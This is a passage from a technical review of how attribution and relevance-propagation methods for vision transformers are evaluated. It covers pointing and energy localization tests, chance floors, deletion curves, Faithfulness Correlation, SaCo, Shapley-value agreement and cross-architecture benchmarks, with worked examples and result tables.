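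The map's values sum to 20, and the values on the swan's patches sum to 9, so the map's energy on the outline is 9/20 = 0.45. Its energy in the box is 16/20 = 0.80. The swan covers 5 of the 16 patches and the box covers 9, so the energy excess is 0.14 for the outline and 0.24 for the box. Relevance rank accuracy, another measure in Quantus, is the fraction of the top k pixels that lie on the object, where k is the number of pixels in the object. Four of the top five patches are on the swan, so the score is 0.80.

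The results also depend on how negative relevance is handled. Suppose the top right patch held −6 instead of 1. The highest signed value would still be the 5 on the water, but the highest absolute value would be the 6 in the corner, outside the box. The energy on the swan would be 9/19 = 0.47 if only positive values count, 9/25 = 0.36 with absolute values, and 9/13 = 0.69 if negative values reduce the total. If negative values reduce the total, enough negative relevance outside the swan could push the score above 1. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem because Score-CAM maps have no negative values, but LRP maps do.

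### Chance floors

The chance floor is the score a map would get without using the image. A random point lands in a box with probability equal to the box's share of the image. The boxes in the Nishankar and colleagues benchmark cover 0.59 of the image on average, so a random point should score about 0.59. The measured random score was 0.61, and sampling error can explain the difference. For energy on the outlines, the chance floor is 0.18, the score of a uniform map.

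A simple rescaling puts the floor at 0 and a perfect score at 1:

rescaled score = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

With a floor of 0.61, AttnLRP's 0.83 on ViT-B/16 becomes 0.22/0.39 = 0.56. Grad-CAM's 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2 becomes −0.15, so its highest point lands in the box less often than a random point would. Rescaling doesn't change the order of methods on a single test, but it shows how far each score is above or below the floor. A raw 0.55 on the outline energy test would rescale to 0.45, a good result for that benchmark.

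A random point is a weak baseline because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle. In the HiLRP paper, Nishankar and colleagues report that always pointing at the centre scores 0.97 on ImageNet-S. HiLRP also scores 0.97 on EfficientViT-B2, so it does no better on this test than a method that ignores both the image and the network. Any method can beat the centre baseline by at most 0.03. HiLRP's result does show that its maps avoid whatever goes wrong with Grad-CAM on that network.

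This problem is much smaller on Zhang and colleagues' datasets, where pointing at the centre scored 69.5% on VOC and 27.7% on COCO. On the HiLRP paper's VOC test, HiLRP scored 0.820 with EfficientViT and 0.865 with PVT v2. These scores are only roughly comparable with the 69.5% because the protocols differ, but they are better evidence of localization than the higher score of 0.97.

### Saturation

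When a test is this easy, good and mediocre maps all score close to 1. In the benchmark, Grad-CAM scores 1.00 under the box test on Swin-B, MaxViT-S and MobileViT v2. Its energy on the outlines is 0.51, 0.60 and 0.55 respectively, so roughly half of each map's value lies off the object. The benchmark has energy scores only for gradient and class-activation methods. The highest is 0.60, and VarGrad, a gradient method, ties with or beats Grad-CAM on five of the eight backbones.

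Nishankar and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the boxes, but one test uses a box and a single point, while the other uses an outline and the whole map. The HiLRP paper reports Grad-CAM's energy in the boxes for four of the backbones, so the effect of using boxes can be separated from the effect of using a single point.

| Grad-CAM on | Peak in box | Energy in box | Energy in outline |
|---|---|---|---|
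| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| MobileViT v2 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| PVT v2 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Chance floor | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.18 |

On Swin-B, scoring the whole map instead of its peak lowers the score by 0.23, and replacing the box with the outline lowers it by another 0.26. The second drop is mostly due to the outline's lower chance score. After rescaling to account for chance, the energy score on Swin-B is 0.44 in the box and 0.40 in the outline, and on PVT v2 it is 0.30 in both. With this correction, most of the drop from a perfect score therefore comes from scoring the whole map.

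Grad-CAM's resolution also limits its energy score. On Swin-B, PVT v2 and MaxViT-S, it computes a map of 7 by 7 cells and enlarges it 32 times in each direction. Even if it highlights the right cells, some of their value falls outside any object that doesn't fill them. The energy of 0.51 is nearly three times the floor, so the maps do find the objects, but they don't trace the objects' outlines, despite their perfect pointing scores.

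Different tests can also favour opposite methods. Zhang and colleagues' contrastive maps were the best at pointing, but did badly when the task was to draw a box around the main object in an ImageNet photograph, with 57.0% of the boxes wrong, compared with 38.7% for the non-contrastive version. The contrastive maps usually highlighted only the most distinctive part of an object, which is enough for the pointing game but not for drawing a box around the whole object.

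### A blob in the middle of the image

Nishankar and colleagues measured how much a map can gain from the position of the objects alone by scoring a central Gaussian, a smooth blob that is brightest in the middle and the same for every image. They report a perfect pointing score for it on the images used for Swin-B and MobileViT v2. The Gaussian peaks at the centre of the image, so it should score the same as the centre point on the same images. The centre point's score of 0.97 therefore presumably comes from a different selection of images.

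They then compared the blob with HiLRP and Grad-CAM on three measures that use the whole map, with 1,000 images and the object boxes as the target. Average precision ranks the pixels by absolute value and measures the share of top-ranked pixels that fall inside the box, averaged over every possible cut-off. Overlap takes the pixels above a threshold and divides the area they share with the box by the total area covered by the pixels, the box or both, using the best threshold from a range.

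| Map | Energy excess | Average precision | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Gaussian | 0.137 | 0.845 | 0.555 |
| HiLRP, Swin-B | 0.159 | 0.745 | 0.438 |
| Grad-CAM, Swin-B | 0.179 | 0.884 | 0.587 |
| HiLRP, PVT v2 | 0.211 | 0.796 | 0.486 |
| Grad-CAM, PVT v2 | 0.124 | 0.826 | 0.564 |
| HiLRP, EfficientViT-B2 | 0.200 | 0.757 | 0.456 |
| Grad-CAM, EfficientViT-B2 | −0.049 | 0.630 | 0.489 |
| HiLRP, MobileViT v2 | 0.203 | 0.777 | 0.486 |
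| Grad-CAM, MobileViT v2 | 0.217 | 0.877 | 0.589 |

The blob scores higher than HiLRP on average precision and overlap for all four networks. Grad-CAM scores higher than the blob on both measures for Swin-B and MobileViT v2, and on overlap for PVT v2. Selecting the entire image gives an overlap equal to the fraction of the image that the box covers. That fraction averages 0.59 here, slightly more than the overlap of any map in the table, so the range of thresholds evidently did not go low enough to select the entire image.

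Nishankar and colleagues conclude that average precision and overlap mostly measure how closely a map matches the extent of a large central object, and they prefer energy excess. This choice favours their own method, which scores below the blob on the two measures they reject, but their reasoning is sound. LRP maps have pixel-level detail and may concentrate on an animal's eyes. Both properties leave much of the box empty without making the explanation worse.

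Energy excess also has a centre bias, since the blob scores 0.137 and a uniform map scores 0. HiLRP has a modest but consistent advantage over the blob, scoring 0.022 higher on Swin-B and 0.063 to 0.074 higher on the other three networks. Grad-CAM ranges from 0.080 above the blob to 0.186 below it.

Grad-CAM's maps correlated with the blob at 0.72 on Swin-B and 0.63 on MobileViT v2, while HiLRP's correlations were between 0.14 and 0.25. Nishankar and colleagues infer that HiLRP follows the objects instead of the usual layout of the photographs. A low correlation alone can't establish this, because random noise would also correlate weakly with the blob, but together with a positive energy excess it is reasonable evidence.

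### Sampling error

A pointing score is a proportion, so its uncertainty depends on the number of images. For a true hit rate p and n images, the 95% margin is approximately

1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

For a score near 0.90, the margin of error is 0.06 with 100 images and 0.02 with 1,000. The HiLRP paper's main comparison of methods and backbones uses 100 images, so AttnLRP's lead over HiLRP on Swin-B, 0.98 to 0.96, is a difference of two images.

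The formula fails for perfect scores, where it gives a margin of zero. A method with a true hit rate of 0.97 would score 100 out of 100 about 5% of the time, so a perfect score on 100 images is barely distinguishable from the centre point's 0.97.

Nishankar and colleagues repeated their two main comparisons with 1,000 images. They estimated uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the same images and recording how much the score varies. On EfficientViT, HiLRP scored 0.936 (interval 0.921 to 0.950) and Grad-CAM scored 0.518 (interval 0.486 to 0.549). HiLRP's score was a little lower than the 0.97 from 100 images, but its lead over Grad-CAM was far too large to be due to chance.

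Smaller gaps need a paired test, which can detect a difference between two methods even where their separate intervals overlap. When both methods explain the same photographs, only the images that one hits and the other misses help to separate them. On PVT v2, HiLRP alone hit the object in 124 of the 1,000 images and Grad-CAM alone in 12, so their scores differ by 112/1,000, or 0.112. If the two methods were equally good, those 136 images should have split about evenly.

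These margins of error don't account for the choice of dataset or pointing game definition. Adding photographs of large central objects would make a score more precise without making the test harder.

### When the evidence is in the background

The most serious objection to localization tests is that they compare a map with the object rather than with what the network used. InterpretDL's documentation states the usual assumption that an explanation should align with the visual objects, but the surroundings may also be useful evidence for a classifier. Suppose that 70% of a network's evidence for "duck" comes from the water. A correct map would put 70% of its relevance on the water and get an energy score of 0.30, while a program that traced the duck without using the network could score 1.

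Zhang and colleagues found examples among their own misses, where the map for "sink" peaked on the faucet and the map for "skis" peaked on the ski poles. They attribute both to the objects often appearing together, which led the network to use one as evidence for the other. If they are right, the maps correctly showed what the network used, and the test wrongly counted them as misses. In another photograph, the map for "father" concentrated on the child. A child is sensible evidence that a man is a father, but a pointing game would count this map as a miss.

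The objection matters in practice for LRP because researchers who tune propagation rules for good localization, as Nishankar and colleagues did with γ, may end up with rules that move relevance onto objects whether or not the network used them. Such rules would be worst in the cases where people most need explanations, such as when a network relies on a shortcut to diagnose a disease.

Localization remains useful for comparing methods that explain the same network on the same images. The network's use of background is then the same for every method, so it cannot easily explain a large difference in scores. On EfficientViT-B2, Grad-CAM had a box score of 0.55, while Integrated Gradients scored 0.90 and occlusion, a perturbation method, scored 0.88. The occlusion result is direct evidence that regions inside the boxes matter to this network, so Grad-CAM's low score is probably due to wrong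 maps rather than the network's use of background. This argument works better for identifying bad maps than for ranking good ones. If two methods score 0.90 and 0.95, the lower-scoring one could be showing the network's use of background more accurately.

Images with several objects make a stronger test, because the experimenter can ask for different classes in the same scene. A method that produces the same map for every class must then fail for some of them, whereas ImageNet photographs with one main object would hardly reveal the problem. Zhang and colleagues saw this with plain Excitation Backprop, whose map for "elephant" also highlighted a zebra. Subtracting the map for "not elephant" removed much of the overlap. On GoogLeNet, this contrastive version raised the score on the difficult images from 60.4% to 72.3% on VOC and from 37.1% to 48.3% on COCO. Sixt and colleagues showed by other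 means that the α1β0 rule has the same weakness.

The grid pointing game largely avoids the background objection, since the water around a duck lies in the same cell as the duck and counts as part of the target. However, the network might still use a lake in a neighbouring photograph as evidence for "duck". Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) ruled this out by altering the networks so that each class score depends on only one cell. Any relevance outside that cell is therefore an error.

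The grid test is harder to run on vision transformers. A two-by-two grid of 224-pixel photographs is 448 pixels wide, but the standard ViT-B/16 has position embeddings for only 196 patches. The experimenter must either shrink each photograph to 112 pixels or stretch the embeddings over 784 patches. Either change gives the network an input unlike those it was trained on. Neither of Nishankar and colleagues' papers reports a grid test, so the localization evidence for HiLRP comes only from ordinary photographs.

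## Perturbation tests and agreement with Shapley values

Localization tests compare a map with a hand-drawn outline, so they can penalize a map for correctly showing that a network relied on the background. Perturbation tests instead use the network as the reference. The experimenter covers part of the image, runs the network again and records how far the class score falls. A map is faithful to the extent that it predicts these changes, so covering high-relevance pixels should lower the score more than covering low-relevance ones.

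Papers that propose a new LRP method for vision transformers usually rely on a test of this kind, and the new method usually scores best. The broadest comparison across architectures used a different perturbation test and could not distinguish between the methods.

### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test ranks the pixels or patches by relevance, replaces them one after another with a fill such as grey, and records the class score after each step. Replacing the most relevant ones first should make the score drop quickly, so a small area under the score curve is good. When the order is reversed, a large area is good because the score should stay high for longer.

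Suppose an image has four patches, which show a swan's head, its body, some water and the sky. The class score is 10. Covering the head lowers the score by 6, the body by 3, the water by 1 and the sky by 0, regardless of which other patches are already covered. One map gives the four patches relevances of 5, 4, 1 and 0, which ranks them correctly. A second map swaps the relevances of the body and the water.

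| Map | Covered first | No patches covered | One | Two | Three | Four | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct order | Most relevant | 10 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Correct order | Least relevant | 10 | 10 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Swapped | Most relevant | 10 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3.4 |
| Swapped | Least relevant | 10 | 10 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 6.6 |

Using the mean score as the area under the curve gives a gap between the two orders of 4.0 for the first map and 3.2 for the second. Random orders would give an average gap of 0.

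An insertion test starts with the whole image covered and restores the most relevant patches first. Achtibat and colleagues point out that this produces the same images as covering the least relevant patches first, but in reverse order, so the areas under the curves are equal. "Insertion minus deletion" is therefore the same measure as "the area between the two deletion curves", as long as both tests use the same fill.

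These curves depend only on how LRP ranks the patches. Relevances of 100, 2, 1 and 0 would score the same as 5, 4, 1 and 0, so a deletion test cannot check whether LRP's values are the right size.

### Faithfulness Correlation and SaCo

Two other tests take the sizes into account. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020) introduced Faithfulness Correlation in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*. The experimenter covers a random set S of pixels, always of the same size, and records two numbers, the total relevance of the covered pixels and the drop in the output. After many random sets, the score is the correlation between the two:

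FC = corr( Σ_(i in S) R_i , f(x) − f(x with S covered) )

The first swan map assigns 9 units of relevance to the head and body patches together, and covering both lowers the score by 9. It assigns 5 units to the body and water patches, and covering those lowers the score by 4. The score falls more when the covered patches have more relevance, so the correlation is high.

The salience-guided faithfulness coefficient, or SaCo, comes from *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* by Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024). It sorts the pixels by relevance and divides the ranking into groups of equal size. The experimenter covers each group on its own, leaving the others visible, and records the drop in the probability of the predicted class. If s_i is the total relevance of group i, and group 1 has the most, then

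SaCo = Σ_(i<j) σ_ij (s_i − s_j) / Σ_(i<j) (s_i − s_j)

where σ_ij is 1 if covering group i caused at least as large a drop as covering group j, and −1 otherwise. The result lies between −1 and 1, and a mistake costs more when the map claimed a large difference between the two groups.

The swapped swan map puts only one pair in the wrong order, the water and the body, whose relevances differ by 3. The differences for all six pairs add up to 18, so SaCo is (15 − 3)/18 = 0.67. If the map had given the water 1.1 instead of 4, the pair would still be in the wrong order and the deletion curves would be the same, but SaCo would be 0.99.

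Neither measure can detect a map whose values add up to the wrong total, because adding the same amount to every pixel or doubling every value leaves both scores unchanged. These perturbation tests therefore complement a conservation check but cannot replace it.

### How the LRP variants score

Achtibat and colleagues compared methods on ViT-B/16 by the area between the two deletion curves, measured in logits. They set the covered pixels to zero. The standard errors were 0.04 or less.

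| Method on ViT-B/16 | Area between curves |
|---|---|
| AttnLRP with the gamma rule | 6.19 |
| CP-LRP with the gamma rule | 6.06 |
| KernelSHAP (an estimate of Shapley values) | 4.71 |
| Attention rollout weighted by gradients | 2.60 |
| CP-LRP with the basic rule | 2.53 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.54 |
| Attention rollout | 1.31 |
| Input times gradient | 0.80 |
| Random order | 0.01 |

The gamma rule raised CP-LRP's score by 3.53, about 27 times AttnLRP's lead of 0.13 over the improved CP-LRP.

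The choice between AttnLRP and CP-LRP may matter more on other architectures. On LLaMA 2, a language model, AttnLRP scored 2.50 on film reviews and CP-LRP scored 1.72. CP-LRP's score rose to 2.09 when only its attention rules were replaced with AttnLRP's. The rest of the gain came from AttnLRP's rules for layers that multiply two branches together. Some newer vision transformers, such as EVA2, have these layers, but ViT-B/16 does not.

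In June 2025, Bakish and colleagues compared PA-LRP, which adds relevance for position, with AttnLRP on three sizes of DeiT. They covered between 10% and 90% of the pixels and measured the area under the accuracy curve. The table shows their results for maps of the predicted class and adds the gap between the two orders.

| Model | Method | Least relevant first (higher is better) | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Gap |
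|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Base | AttnLRP | 52.2 | 10.8 | 41.4 |
| DeiT-Base | PA-LRP | 55.0 | 9.9 | 45.1 |
| DeiT-Small | AttnLRP | 50.7 | 10.5 | 40.2 |
| DeiT-Small | PA-LRP | 53.5 | 9.1 | 44.3 |
| DeiT-Tiny | AttnLRP | 43.8 | 2.8 | 41.0 |
| DeiT-Tiny | PA-LRP | 50.1 | 3.6 | 46.5 |

Bakish and colleagues repeated the tests with maps of the labelled class. Over both sets, PA-LRP won all six comparisons in which the least relevant pixels were covered first, but lost three of the six in which the most relevant were covered first. Its gap was larger in all six cases. They observe that AttnLRP's maps pick out a few patches, while position relevance spreads over the whole object. That would fit the results, since a map that includes the whole object keeps it visible for longer when the least relevant pixels are covered first, but does not necessarily identify the most important patch.

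A year later, GradSkip outperformed PA-LRP and other methods. Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) proposed it in *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers*. GradSkip differs from the LRP variants in two main ways. It gives more weight to attention heads that have strong gradients and concentrate on few patches, and it divides relevance between each block and its residual connection according to their estimated influence. It also rescales relevance at every layer to keep the total constant. The values start out non-negative and add up to 1, so the map cannot show evidence against a class or divide up the logit.

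Buratti and colleagues measured insertion minus deletion on 5,000 ImageNet images with three fills: the mean colour, black and random values.

| Method | ViT-Base: mean | black | random | DeiT-Base: mean | black | random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradSkip | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| PA-LRP | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| AttnLRP | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
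| Chefer, Gur and Wolf | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| CP-LRP | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

GradSkip's closest rival was MUTEX, a perturbation method that scored between 0.40 and 0.44 and needed about 14 times as much computation.

Two details weaken these results. Buratti and colleagues used the same measures, network and dataset to choose GradSkip's two settings and to report its performance. With the mean fill, the worst setting they tried scored 0.32, the same as PA-LRP. They tuned the other methods too, so the comparison may still be fair, but 0.45 is probably somewhat optimistic. Also, four of the ten rival methods, including that of Chefer, Gur and Wolf, have the same three ImageNet scores on ViT-Base as on DeiT-Base. This is very unlikely for two networks with different weights, so a copying error seems possible.

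In *LibraGrad*, Mehri and colleagues' own method also did best on their patch test. On DeiT3-H, they found that CP-LRP did much better than AttnLRP, the reverse of Achtibat and colleagues' ranking. Researchers have little reason to publish a method that loses on the test they chose, so a win in the paper that introduces a method is weak evidence. Results for methods the experimenters did not invent are more informative. Among these, the best-supported claim is that PA-LRP improves on AttnLRP on isotropic models, because Buratti and colleagues found the same order with both networks and all three fills. Their evidence that AttnLRP improves on CP-LRP is mixed, because the order changes with the fill.

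### A test that could not separate the methods

The August 2026 benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, which compared 13 methods on eight backbones, should have been more neutral. They measured Faithfulness Correlation on 1,000 images, and every average was close to zero, from −0.072 to +0.085. AttnLRP scored −0.009 on ViT-B/16. Scores for individual images had a standard deviation of about 0.23.

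They then ran a Friedman test on the 11 methods with results for every backbone. The test ranks the methods on each backbone and checks whether their average ranks differ by more than expected from chance. For Faithfulness Correlation, the p-value was 0.57, so the data show no consistent ranking. The same test found clear differences between the methods on the pointing game and stability. The test left out AttnLRP, so the null result provides little direct evidence about LRP.

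In the HiLRP paper, Nishankar and colleagues call the cause "architectural rather than statistical". They argue that modern vision transformers are so robust that covering an important region hardly changes the logit, so the test has nothing to measure. If so, an older convolutional network such as ResNet-50 should do better, but its averages in the benchmark range from −0.024 to +0.054, which is just as close to zero.

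The test's settings are a more likely cause. Each run covers 224 of the image's 50,176 pixel positions, or about 0.4%, chosen at random. On ViT-B/16, that is roughly one pixel per 256-pixel patch. No run covers an important region, and the random sets differ little in what they remove because each is spread thinly over the whole image. A network of any design would probably respond weakly.

The benchmark also used only 20 runs per image. Over 20 runs, the correlation between two unrelated quantities has a standard deviation of about 1/√19 = 0.23, which is the spread Nishankar and colleagues found. With the 100 runs that Quantus uses by default, the standard deviation would be about 0.10.

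The benchmark also takes the absolute value of every map before scoring it, which is a problem particularly for signed maps. If two pixels have relevances of 3 and −3, LRP predicts that covering both will leave the score unchanged, but the absolute map predicts a drop of 6. This cannot fully explain the low scores, because Grad-CAM has no negative values and also scored near zero.

The HiLRP paper uses the wrong comparison when it states that the averages lie within the noise. The spread of 0.23 applies to single images, while the average over 1,000 independent images would have a standard error of 0.007. Several averages are many times larger than that, possibly because the random seed was fixed. If every image received the same 20 sets of pixels, the errors would not cancel out across images. The Friedman test is a sounder basis for the null result, but it tests for a ranking shared by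 all the backbones and could miss differences that exist on only one.

Other tests show that transformers do respond to larger or more selective changes. On ViT-B/16, AttnLRP's deletion curves were more than 6 logits apart, compared with 0.01 for a random order. The benchmark also includes Faithfulness Estimate, which takes the pixels in order of relevance, 448 at a time, and compares each group's relevance with the change in output. On this measure, occlusion maps scored 0.234 on the transformer EfficientViT-B1, slightly above ResNet-50's best score of 0.229. The Friedman test gave a p-value of 0.011, or 0.055 after correction for testing five measures. On ViT-B/16, AttnLRP scored −0.025, and the best method, RISE, which averages random masks, scored only 0.089.

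In the benchmark, Nishankar and colleagues limit their claim to the settings they used and suggest trying others. The HiLRP paper concludes that Faithfulness Correlation cannot distinguish between methods on modern vision transformers at all, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. A fairer test would cover whole patches, keep the signs of the maps and use several hundred runs per image.

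### What replaces the removed pixels

Every perturbation test must replace the pixels it removes, and the choice of replacement can favour some methods. LRP gives no relevance to pixels of average colour, because preprocessing sets them to 0. If the replacement value is also 0, replacing such a pixel changes nothing, so the map's relevance of 0 is automatically correct. Painting the same pixels black may change the prediction considerably, because preprocessing turns black into about −2.1 in the red channel.

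In Buratti and colleagues' results, AttnLRP and PA-LRP did slightly worse with a black fill than with the mean colour on both networks, as this argument predicts. CP-LRP did slightly better with black, which the argument doesn't explain. As a result, AttnLRP beat CP-LRP with the mean and random fills but lost to it with black.

Covered images also look unlike anything in the training data, so the score may drop because the image is strange rather than because evidence is missing. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, recommend combining the two deletion orders to make rankings less dependent on the fill. In the swan example, suppose every grey patch lowers the score by an extra 0.5 because it looks odd. The mean scores for the correct map fall from 3 and 7 to 2 and 6, but the gap is still 4. The bias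 cancels only if the fill lowers the score by the same amount everywhere. Insertion minus deletion already combines the two orders, but Buratti and colleagues' ranking of AttnLRP and CP-LRP still depended on the fill.

The shape of the covered area can also distort the test. If a good map marks exactly the swan and the experimenter covers those pixels in grey, the network may still recognize the swan from its silhouette. The score then stays high, and the test rates the map poorly because it was precise. ROAD, a procedure from *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* by Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), makes the silhouette harder to see by filling each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. The fill may still look unnatural when the missing area is large.

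Isotropic vision transformers allow a cleaner solution. Attention accepts any number of tokens, and each token's position embedding encodes its place in the image, so the experimenter can drop the tokens of the removed patches and run the network on the rest. This avoids having to choose a fill and leaves no grey silhouette. It also removes the patches' position embeddings, which grey patches would keep. That would suit PA-LRP, whose maps combine relevance for content and position.

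Dropping tokens also has limits. Most networks were not trained on incomplete sets of patches, and the method cannot remove anything smaller than a patch. It also doesn't work on most hierarchical models. Swin needs complete windows and merges patches in groups of four, and PVT's convolutions need a full grid. A comparison across architectures would have to go back to some kind of fill, or use different removal methods on different networks.

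### Agreement with Shapley values

Like leave-one-out, covering one region at a time underestimates redundant evidence. Shapley values avoid this by averaging a region's contribution over the different orders in which regions can be added. If the swan's head and body each add 6 points to the class score alone, and together also add 6, then the first one added contributes 6 and the second contributes 0. Averaged over both orders, each gets 3.

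To estimate Shapley values for an image, researchers start with every region missing, restore the regions one at a time in a random order, and credit each with the change in the model's score when it is restored. They average each region's credit over many sampled orders, because n regions have n! possible orders. The values add up to the full image's score minus the empty image's score.

In the HiLRP paper, Nishankar and colleagues used 64 random orders for each of 50 images. Their regions were SLIC segments, which are groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. They then computed the rank correlation between the Shapley values and each attribution method's scores.

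| Method | Swin-T | PVT-v2 | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiLRP | 0.528 | 0.531 | 0.417 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.515 | 0.449 | 0.077 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.312 | 0.260 | 0.321 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.192 | 0.279 | 0.281 |
| Plain gradient | 0.214 | 0.137 | 0.240 |

The 95% intervals extend about 0.06 in each direction. On Swin-T and PVT-v2, HiLRP and Grad-CAM are not clearly different, but both score well above the gradient methods. On EfficientViT-B2, Grad-CAM's agreement is close to zero, and HiLRP's lead over it is far too large to be noise. HiLRP's lead over SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies of the image, is less certain because the intervals overlap. The comparison doesn't include AttnLRP, so it doesn't test whether HiLRP's own rules improved the agreement.

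These correlations are also evidence against the explanation that transformers are too robust for perturbation tests. Shapley values come entirely from removing parts of the image and recording the output. If these removals hardly changed the logits, the values would be mostly noise, and no map could reach a correlation of 0.5 with them.

Nishankar and colleagues describe Shapley values as an axiomatic reference, meaning that they follow from a few general requirements for a fair division. The experimenter still has to define what is being divided, by choosing the segments and what replaces a missing one. If grey replaces missing segments, removing a segment that is already that grey doesn't change the image, so its Shapley value is 0 even if its colour helped to identify the object. Most steps of the calculation also use images with large parts missing, on which the network may behave unusually.

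The comparison treats all the pixels in a segment as one unit. SLIC may split a striped animal into many pieces, or join a white swan's edge to bright water. An LRP map that correctly distinguishes the eye from the feathers around it scores no higher for doing so if both fall in the same segment. Segment size may also inflate the scores. Large segments tend to have more effect on the output, and if the comparison adds up the relevance in each segment, even a uniform map ranks the large ones first. The score expected by chance could therefore be above zero, and scoring a uniform map in the same way would show by how much. Nishankar and colleagues recommend repeating the test with segments that follow objects and with larger samples.

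Deletion tests and agreement with Shapley values measure different properties of a relevance map. In Achtibat and colleagues' experiment, KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values, scored 4.71 on the deletion test, below both LRP variants that used the gamma rule. Shapley values summarize a region's contribution over many partly covered images, while a deletion curve follows one sequence of deletions.

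## Comparisons across architectures

A method's score on ViT-B/16 is weak evidence of how well it works on Swin or EfficientViT unless it behaves similarly on all three. One way to check this is to change only the network and keep the images, tests and settings the same. Two papers from 2026 did this for vision transformers on a larger scale than earlier work.

### Eight networks under one protocol

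In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, published in August 2026, Nishankar and colleagues explained eight pretrained networks' predictions on the same 1,000 ImageNet-S photographs, each 224 pixels wide. ResNet-50 represented convolutional networks and ViT-B/16 isotropic transformers. The other six were Swin-B, PVT v2, MaxViT-S, MobileViT v2 and two sizes of EfficientViT. Each map explained the class the network predicted and was rescaled in the same way before scoring. The benchmark uses the pointing game, Max-Sensitivity, two perturbation tests and sparseness, which measures how concentrated a map's values are.

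Eleven of the 13 methods run on every backbone. The other two, attention rollout and AttnLRP, have scores only for ViT-B/16, where AttnLRP came fourth in the pointing game with 0.83, behind Grad-CAM, LIME and SmoothGrad. (LIME hides random groups of neighbouring pixels and fits a simple linear model to the network's responses.)

The rankings of these 11 methods by pointing score agreed only weakly across backbones. The correlation averaged 0.35 over all 28 pairs of backbones (95% interval 0.21 to 0.48) and was 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2. Randomly shuffled rankings had an average correlation of 0.00, with a standard deviation of 0.06, so some of the agreement is real. Nishankar and colleagues conclude that rankings established on convolutional networks do not reliably transfer to transformers.

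Repeating the calculation on the published scores reproduces the average of 0.35, and splitting the pairs into groups shows which groups the disagreement comes from. The last column excludes Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, a variant that uses higher-order derivatives to compute a separate weight for each location.

| Pairs of backbones | All 11 methods | Without the two class-activation methods |
|---|---|---|
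| All 28 pairs | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Neither is an EfficientViT (15 pairs) | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| One is an EfficientViT (12 pairs) | −0.02 | 0.53 |
| The two EfficientViTs (1 pair) | 0.67 | 0.40 |

Most of the failure to transfer comes from two related methods, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, on two related networks, ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2. Grad-CAM ties for first place on ResNet-50 but comes last on EfficientViT-B2, and Grad-CAM++ falls almost as far. Excluding both methods raises the correlation between the two networks from 0.17 to 0.87. Excluding methods after seeing the results inflates the agreement, and nine methods is a small sample, but the difference is too large to ignore.

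The rankings also don't split between convolutional networks and transformers. PVT v2's ranking correlates at 0.82 with that of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, but at only 0.47 with that of ViT-B/16, a fellow transformer. Nishankar and colleagues describe the rankings as least related between the architectural extremes, ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, but several pairs of transformers agree less than those two do. The lowest correlation is −0.34, between Swin-B and EfficientViT-B1.

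A method can rank similarly across architectures even when its quality differs greatly. Integrated Gradients scored 0.92 on ResNet-50 and 0.90 on EfficientViT-B2, but 0.64 on ViT-B/16, barely above the chance floor of 0.61. Someone who had validated the method only on ResNet-50 would greatly overestimate its quality on ViT-B/16.

### LRP on eight transformers

The benchmark includes AttnLRP results for only one network, so it cannot show whether LRP transfers to other architectures. The HiLRP paper of September 2026 supplies the missing results. Nishankar and colleagues added DeiT-B and the convolutional network ConvNeXt-B, making ten architectures in total, and ran both AttnLRP and HiLRP on the eight transformers.

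The two papers share four authors. Ten methods also have identical pointing scores in both papers on all eight shared backbones, although one paper reports using 1,000 images and the other 100. The papers are therefore one body of evidence, and their agreement about Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad is not a replication. The later paper mainly adds the two LRP columns and the two extra networks to the pointing results.

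| Backbone | AttnLRP | HiLRP | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | – | – | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| ConvNeXt-B | – | – | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| ViT-B | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| DeiT-B | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Swin-B | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| PVT v2 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| MobileViT v2 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
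| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Mean of the eight transformers | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Range on the eight transformers | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.10 |

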